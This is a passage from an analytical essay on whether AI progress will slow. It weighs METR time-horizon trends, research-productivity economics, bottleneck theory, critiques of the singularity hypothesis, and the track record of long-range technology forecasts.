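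That is partly because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks took a human 16 hours or more, and of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on just five and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and warns that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. When METR added Mythos, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. However, the shortage of hard tasks matters little to whether there is a ceiling at three or four hours, because a model that completes most of METR's tasks has clearly passed four hours, though it may be much better than its score.

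The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, that the graph covers only software, and that Mythos was close to the existing trend on a broader index. At 80% success, Mythos's horizon was only about four hours. These are good reasons not to equate a 16-hour horizon with the ability to do a programmer's job, but they don't show that progress is slowing, because the trend Mythos was close to is rising.

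### Is every doubling equally hard?

On METR's chart, an increase in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is the same height as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) find in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the two increases are not equally hard.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve shared by all models, let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and fitted the curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Their method did better than METR's on results held back from the fit. They found that difficulty rises in nearly a straight line over most of the range but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do 3-minute tasks needs only a little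 improvement to do 30-minute ones.

They accept the exponential trend as an observed fact, and their model doesn't use release dates. But the model changes what each doubling means. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, from December 2024, had one of about 40 minutes, so much of the growth in that period was in the range where a doubling took a smaller gain in ability. Doublings since then have needed larger gains. If the doubling time stayed the same, ability by this measure was improving faster than before.

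Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall", people need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI capability. Steady exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete could therefore correspond to slowing, constant or accelerating improvement in ability, depending on the scale.

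Skeptics can't use this objection to show that progress is slowing, because "slowing" also presupposes a scale. The objection is weaker against forecasts about particular tasks, such as whether an AI system will be able to do a week of programming by a given date. That is a factual question, and task length is a reasonable measure for it even if some hours of work are harder than others.

### Measurements since mid-2026

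METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. To get these figures, METR added much longer tasks, and most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates. The doubling time falls between the 131 days since 2023 and the 89 days since 2024, but those figures come from a different set of tasks, so neither comparison means much.

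These results also bear on the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, in which reasoning ability reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2026. Base ability had already passed half of its own ceiling, so neither could double after that date, and the horizon could grow less than fourfold. The model still allows growth by a factor of 2.5, from the 16 hours of Mythos to a 40-hour working week. But if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass four times its June level in January 2027, and the two-part model will have failed as well.

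The broader index that Marcus mentioned is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

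The writer and investor Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has gone with a gain of about five of these points. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. The second figure is close to METR's 3.6 months, but this agreement is not independent evidence because the five-point rule comes partly from METR's own data.

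Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. This is a harder test than that of Ge and colleagues, who scored curves on the same AI models used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

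METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index consists of easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

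Anthropic's acceleration may not reflect the whole field, since Naam points out that the company was partly catching up with its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's finding but concedes that, judging by public models alone, Mythos could have been a single jump while the rate otherwise stayed the same, which would not be a slowdown either. The evidence for a recent acceleration at Anthropic therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

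Naam mainly argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using company data on real research tasks, he estimates that AI's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes successfully 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' extrapolations implied.

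This is the best recent evidence for a skeptic, but it suggests that AI capabilities are lower and growing more slowly than forecast, not that they are levelling off. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October thus did better than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the task length they could manage at that fairly low level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. The exact rate is uncertain because employees may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved.

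### How long should a trend last?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that people keep announcing that a trend is ending just when they happen to be looking at it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, his Astral Codex Ten reply to the S-curve argument, he cites United Nations forecasters, who have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to flatten out in countries where they then kept falling. His favourite example is the paper by Ge and colleagues.

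He says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can forecast an epidemic. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will, on average, go on for about as long as it has already lasted. Most people date the current era of AI progress from 2019, so the default forecast in 2026 was another seven years of progress.

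He assumes that trend lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, which allows for a few extremely long-lived trends. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + s) of lasting at least s more years. This trend has lasted seven years, so its probability of lasting at least two more is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

The figure depends heavily on both the formula and the starting date. With this formula, seven more years is the median, while the average is infinite. Alexander's statement of the law makes seven years the average. That requires squaring the fraction, which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%. Without squaring, the chance is 18% for someone who counts from 2017, which Alexander also mentions, and 50% for someone who thinks a new and faster trend began in 2024.

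The rule also doesn't distinguish a slowdown from a speed-up, because Alexander applies it to the time before a trend "changes shape". METR's 196-day trend arguably changed shape around 2023 or 2024 by getting steeper. A long record can mislead too. By 1960 von Foerster's population hyperbola had held for nearly two thousand years, so the rule would have given it less than a 1% chance of ending within twelve years, but it ended in the early 1970s.

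The trend in AI has continued since Alexander wrote, but his own formula made that about 90% likely, so it hardly tests the formula. His rule works better as a reply to people who offer no reason for a slowdown than as a forecast. He accepts that any decent account of what drives the trend should take precedence over it.

Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The reasoning is presumably that a company can multiply a small budget very quickly, but a large one can grow only about as fast as total spending. METR's November results show no such slowdown yet, though the prediction extends through 2027.

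## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have evidence that steady progress in most fields depends on research budgets that keep growing, and no company can keep multiplying its budget forever. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that the growth the US economy gets from each researcher halves about every 13 years. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more work than the one before. That would give weak skeptics a reason to expect a slowdown, which an S-curve alone can't provide.

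### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If 100 plant breeders can raise crop yields by 2% a year, but a generation later it takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was. In many economic models, research productivity stays constant, so a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing exponentially forever.

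Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with a college degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, even if the labs spent some of it on equipment. For computer chips, that number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

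| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
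| All cancers, all publications | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Research productivity nearly always declines, but the size of the decline depends a lot on what counts as research. For chips, the decline ranges from 8-fold on the narrowest count of the whole industry's spending to 26-fold on the broadest. For corn, including research on pesticides and herbicides as well as seeds shrinks the decline from 52-fold to 12-fold. Cotton is an exception, because its research became more productive on the broader count.

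The medical figures are the roughest. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by the number of scientific publications and results by years of life saved. In 1985, each publication of a clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But productivity had been rising until 1985, so that year was close to the peak. The number of publications also goes up when scientists spread the same work over more papers.

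A decline in research productivity in every field would matter less if new fields kept opening up, as in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves. Data for the whole economy can test this idea because they include the gains from new industries. Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Its growth slowed by less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold. New fields appeared, but not fast enough to keep research productivity from falling.

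### How much must research effort grow?

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the United States falls by 5.3% a year. At that rate, an economy that needs 1,000 researchers today to keep its productivity growing at 1.5% a year would need 2,000 after 13 years, 4,000 after 26 and 8,000 after 39.

If the country stayed at 1,000 researchers, growth would fall, but it would take longer than 13 years to halve. Ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easier ones, and a smaller research effort uses those up more slowly. Bloom and colleagues express this with a formula:

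growth rate of A = α × S / A^β

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. If S is constant, this is the formula Sandberg discusses for the growth of knowledge, where φ = 1 − β. For the US economy, β is about 3.4. With a fixed 1,000 researchers, the growth rate would then take about 19 years to halve.

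For chips, β is only 0.2. After chip density doubles, the next 1% improvement takes about 15% more research than before, compared with almost 11 times as much after the productivity of the whole economy doubles. Research productivity in chips fell so quickly because the industry progressed so much, so the decline is weak evidence for pessimism. The number of transistors per chip rose more than a millionfold while the effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold.

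Fisher and Severini cite the halving of research productivity every 13 years as evidence against transformationalists, who they say would expect it to double instead. But transformationalists only need research effort to grow faster than difficulty, which could happen in a field with a low β even if productivity didn't rise. Bloom and colleagues don't estimate β for AI research, and their estimates for chips and for the whole economy lead to very different forecasts.

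### Is it ideas or growth that has become scarce?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" According to the OECD, this choice of measure has been central to the debate over the paper. If a team of breeders adds two bushels an acre to corn yields every year, that is 4% growth when the yield is 50 bushels, but 1.3% when it is 150. By the percentage measure, the team has become a third as productive, although it still adds two bushels an acre each year.

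This objection is fair for crops, but it doesn't explain the medical results. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life, and for medicines they counted the new drugs that US regulators approved. New drugs per unit of research still fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of the 1970 level by 2014.

Newer studies of American firms challenge the claim about ideas more directly. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents for each unit of R&D. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has also stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the typical patent hasn't lost much of its value and that firms aren't simply patenting lesser inventions. The growth that firms achieve apart from their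 patents has declined.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), which uses census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, offers a possible explanation. The return on R&D rose sharply over that period, but new products also seem to have made rival firms' technology obsolete sooner. A company can then profit from an invention mostly by replacing a competitor's recent invention, and the economy as a whole gains much less.

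None of this brings back the old rate of growth per researcher. But *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, points out that it does change how much AI could help. A vast supply of AI researchers is just what the economy needs if ideas have become harder to find, but more researchers, human or AI, will help much less if firms have plenty of ideas and something else holds back growth.

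### Bottlenecks between industries

*Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2023) explains how rapid innovation in computing could coexist with slow economic growth. An industry depends on several suppliers, and the one that improves most slowly limits how much the industry can benefit from progress by the others. For example, better engine software and safety sensors can't improve a car much if its battery stays the same.

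An industry with two suppliers should do worse if one becomes 6% more productive each year and the other doesn't improve than if both improve by 3%, even though the average is the same. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for this effect in 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. Doubling the variance of productivity growth among an industry's suppliers was associated with productivity growth about 0.9 percentage points a year slower in the industry itself.

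The variance rose over those decades. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if it had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 as it did. This hypothetical growth rate was above the rates of the two previous decades in their 2023 draft, but is close to them in the published version (2024).

Industries and their suppliers might also slow down together for some unrelated reason. To check, Acemoglu and colleagues used innovation in other countries to predict how unevenly American suppliers would progress, and got similar results. *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* raises a harder problem, which is that their account doesn't address the main turning points in American productivity growth since the Second World War: it slowed in the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. Bottlenecks may well slow growth without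 being the main reason its pace changed.

The theory also gives reason for optimism. Lithium-ion batteries removed a long-standing bottleneck and made electric cars practical, along with drones and other products that few people had foreseen. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes a prediction by Acemoglu and colleagues, which they call "perhaps even rash", that productivity in the whole economy should take off rapidly if the lagging industries catch up. Skeptics who rely on bottlenecks therefore have to explain why AI won't help remove them.

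Fisher and Severini describe a race between innovations and bottlenecks, both of which arise in proportion to existing technology. A new bottleneck makes the next step harder but doesn't undo earlier progress. The race leads to a singularity only if each innovation makes the next one easier by more than new bottlenecks make it harder. Fisher and Severini don't regard stagnation, a steady state or a singularity as permanent, and history could alternate between them.

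They don't explain how to count bottlenecks, so nobody can check directly which side is ahead. The formula of Bloom and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the growth of research effort and the growth of difficulty. In the United States since the 1930s, effort has grown by 4.3% a year and research productivity has fallen by 5.1% a year. That is close to a steady state, leaning slightly towards stagnation. Growth can therefore stay fairly steady despite a 41-fold fall in research productivity, as long as research funding keeps growing.

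### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimates how much AI will add to productivity over ten years. He relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, which in this case comes down to one multiplication:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* cites a 2023 study that found AI could affect about 20% of job tasks in the United States. It also cites a study of computer vision, which found that within ten years companies could profitably automate about 23% of the tasks that machines will eventually be able to do. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6% of job tasks.

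Early experiments suggest that AI cuts the cost of labour in a task by about 27%. Labour makes up just over half of total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. In harder tasks, such as management, AI would have to learn mainly by imitating people, and he doubts it would outperform them. Allowing for this lowers the estimated gain to about 0.5%, which he told MIT was "better than zero" but disappointing.

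The 23% is the weakest number, because it comes from systems that analyse images but Acemoglu applies it to every kind of AI. Correcting it would still leave the gain small. If companies could profitably automate all the exposed tasks, the gain would be 2.9%. If the savings were also twice as large, it would be 5.8%, or less than 0.6% a year.

The 20% matters more because it describes what people in 2023 thought AI could do. AGI would by definition be able to do most kinds of work. If AI affected 80% of tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 40%. Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast of what happens if AI's abilities stay roughly where they were, so it isn't evidence that they will.

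*Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu for setting out to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but omitting the most important ones, especially its effect on research. If AI sped up research enough to raise annual productivity growth by just 0.1 percentage points, productivity would be about 1% higher after ten years, a larger gain than his whole estimate.

Fisher and Severini report that he stops at ten years because he doubts anyone can forecast AI's effect on research productivity further ahead. That is a reasonable reason not to estimate the effect. But leaving it out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero for the first ten years, and anyone who expects AGI by 2030 thinks the effect will begin within that time.

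### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) uses the economists' findings to argue against a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

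Supporters of the hypothesis assume very fast growth. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He argues that it could fail because good ideas run out, bottlenecks slow a process down even if everything else speeds up, and physical constraints limit growth.

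He then looks at the evidence philosophers have given and finds very little. David Chalmers argues that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that progress will keep the same pace through many rounds of self-improvement. Bostrom offers more detail. For example, he suggests that engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer might quickly find ways to make it run faster. Thorstad finds that plausible, but notes that it describes a burst of early progress rather than a sustained explosion.

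Thorstad's argument that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance is less convincing, because the shape of the growth depends on the scale used. The ratings of chess programs, one of his examples, are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a fixed opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in that ratio. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, does grow exponentially, though its choice of scale is open to the same question.

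Thorstad has a good case that the philosophers he discusses haven't justified their growth assumptions, so an intelligence explosion remains unproven. How unlikely it is depends on what happens when AI takes over the research.

### What if AI does the research?

People have kept up exponential progress in chips by adding researchers, and AI could add them far faster because many copies of a trained model can run at once. Thorstad anticipates this reply and argues that ideas run out because of the problem, not who is working on it, so an AI researcher would also find the easy discoveries first. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

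The decline in research productivity compounds, as Thorstad says, but this leaves out research effort, which compounds too. Suppose β for AI software were 0.2, as for chips, and the software became a thousand times more efficient. Further progress would be about four times as hard, but the same computers could run a thousand times as many AI researchers, so progress would be much faster than before.

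Growth accelerates if each doubling of the technology raises research effort more than it raises the difficulty of further progress. Suppose research effort S in the formula is proportional to A^k, where k measures how strongly better technology increases effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(k − β). It rises over time if k is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if k is smaller.

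If doubling the efficiency of software doubles the number of AI researchers it can support, k is 1. Using the β for chips, each doubling of the technology would make growth 1.7 times as fast, whereas using the β for the whole economy, each doubling would cut growth to about a fifth of its previous rate. The economists' evidence therefore supports either an explosion or a rapid slowdown, depending on which field AI research resembles.

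The value of k could also be well below 1. Many copies of one model may duplicate each other's work. Researchers have to run experiments, and an AI experiment can occupy many computers for weeks, however many AI researchers are waiting for the result. If doubling software efficiency raised useful research effort by only 10%, even the β of chips would be too high for growth to accelerate.

If machines did all the work in factories as well as laboratories, they could build more machines, which growth models can include as another source of research effort. Research effort would then keep growing even if technology did not improve, and better technology would speed up the building. Under those assumptions, growth can accelerate even when β is 3.4, until energy, land or materials run short. Thorstad acknowledges that some arguments for the singularity hypothesis already allow for falling research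 productivity, including the growth model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2021. A critic of such models therefore has to dispute how much of the work machines will do.

At present, machines do only part of the work of research. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's research tasks of two to four hours. Thorstad uses an example from computing to explain why the remaining part matters. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Similarly, if AI did nine-tenths of research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, ten years of progress would take one year. Better AI would then speed up research further only by taking over some of the work people still did.

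A limit of that kind would rule out Bostrom's 18 months to infinity, but it might not delay AGI. Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may be no serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

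## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Forecasters have predicted the cost of existing technologies fairly well but have been poor at predicting when new ones will be invented. Many twentieth-century forecasters expected human-level machines much too early, while forecasters since 2022 have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Few of the forecasts that anyone has scored were made ten or more years ahead, so the evidence is weaker than people on either side tend to suggest.

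### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on famous cases, with believers citing apparent successes and skeptics citing failures, and neither side counts the forecasts it left out. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts and commissioned a new study of forecasts for at least ten years ahead. He mainly found that it is hard to learn much from any of these studies.

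Vague wording is one reason. A forecast from 1964 said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Another forecast from that year promised "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can mark that right or wrong without deciding what a high-IQ machine is. By contrast, anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. (It had about 6.1 billion.)

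Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who got half of their predictions right was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Most old forecasts lack a baseline, the score a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have achieved on the same questions. Without one, a high hit rate may only show that the questions were easy.

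These problems affect even the best-known work of professional futurism. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list in 2002, and that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

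Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident, though he admits the passage is ambiguous. It is harder to say whether 45% is a bad result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. The list also contained only predictions that something would happen, so every miss had to be too optimistic, and the list can't show how many inventions Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee.

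### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. Experts made 62 of these predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the rest.

The experts' dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) expected it in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not visibly improve the predictions and that people should be much less certain about any predicted date.

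They also tested the theory that AI researchers predict that human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The study shows disagreement among the predictions much more clearly than inaccuracy. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every prediction that had come due was wrong, and none could yet have been proved right. Most of the 95 predictions must be wrong because they contradict one another, but the data can't show whether the typical date was too early or too late. A prediction made in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030, for example, is still open.

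Armstrong and Sotala think people can predict progress fairly well if it takes only hard work and money, as with the release date of a video game. Insights are much harder to predict. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, because mathematicians would hardly try to predict when it will be solved. But unpredictable discoveries can come sooner or later than people expect, so their unpredictability alone is not a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

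### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for showing how poorly political experts forecast. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying there was no evidence that forecasters could "predict anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But Tetlock had also collected some 25-year forecasts, and by 2022 he could score them.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of long-range political forecasts. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and back the claim with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same kind of question, along with 40 about whether particular borders would change. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a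 commentary on the study, contrasts this systematic scoring with cherry-picking one good or bad past prediction.

The study uses the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability a forecaster gave to an event and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. These are the average scores for 25 years ahead:

| Forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
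|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always the true average frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The second row is a demanding baseline, because nobody in 1997 could have known how often change would occur over the next 25 years. Both experts and non-experts beat it on both subjects. Experts on nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave them 52% and 13%. On borders, experts did no better than non-experts.

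This is evidence against the claim that predictions so far ahead mean nothing, but it is narrow. The nuclear result depends on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and at most fifteen experts. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they admit they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. The bomb was also more than forty years old in 1988, so the forecasters had to predict who would build a known technology, which is easier than predicting when someone will invent an unknown one.

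Tetlock and colleagues also calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. The proliferation experts had given such a war a 5% chance within ten years, compared with 13% from the others, so they would have scored worse. Forecasters who give an unlikely event a lower probability than others do will score better as long as the event doesn't happen.

### Extending a cost trend

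Forecasts of cost avoid many of these problems because prices are numbers, and researchers can test a forecasting rule on old data thousands of times. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they used only the six years of data up to that point to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

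Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size is K. Each year's cost starts from wherever the last shock left it, so a bad year isn't made up later and the shocks accumulate. To forecast τ years ahead, they extend the average past change, which takes y to y + μτ. The expected squared error is approximately

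K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ. The term τ comes from the accumulating shocks. The term τ²/m comes from the error in estimating μ, because a small mistake in the yearly rate matters more the longer it continues. At short horizons the shocks cause most of the error, but once τ is greater than m, the mistake in the rate causes more.

In the tests, errors grew with the forecast horizon much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, and the corrected model matched the errors well.

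They applied it to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes they estimated μ at −0.10, or about 10% cheaper each year, and K at 0.15. Since 2030 is 17 years after 2013, τ is 17. The forecast change in the logarithm of the price is therefore −1.7, and the median forecast price is 0.82 × e^−1.7, or about $0.15 per watt.

The squared error is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, and its square root is 0.76. Correcting for runs of good and bad years raises the square root to about 1.03. A 95% range extends about two of these errors either side of the median. Dividing and multiplying the median price by about 7.6 gives a range from 2 cents to about $1.13. There is about a 5% chance that solar panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

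The top of that range is more than fifty times the bottom, so a company might not find it very useful. Still, it is a forecast for 17 years ahead with a margin of error that has worked for other technologies. Strong skeptics who say such forecasts can't be meaningful need to make an exception for costs.

Farmer and Lafond's results give weak skeptics a little support. The model includes no upper limit on progress, and more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than the model forecast. But the difference was small, and they had much less data for those horizons.

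The method also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because nobody forecasting at the time could have known which technologies would be among the 53 that improved. Nuclear power was among the 13 left out, because its cost had risen. For decades, experts had estimated the cost of American nuclear power at about a third of what it turned out to be.

More basically, the model only works for products with a price history. It could give a range for the cost of computing in 2040, but it can't predict what anyone will be able to do with that computing, or when someone will invent a missing method. Kurzweil's forecasts have the same limit, because cheap hardware alone doesn't establish that AGI will follow.

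### Forecasters on AI since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts took part. The tournament rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

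Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. Both groups had been surprised by AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
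| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters in the same tournament greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

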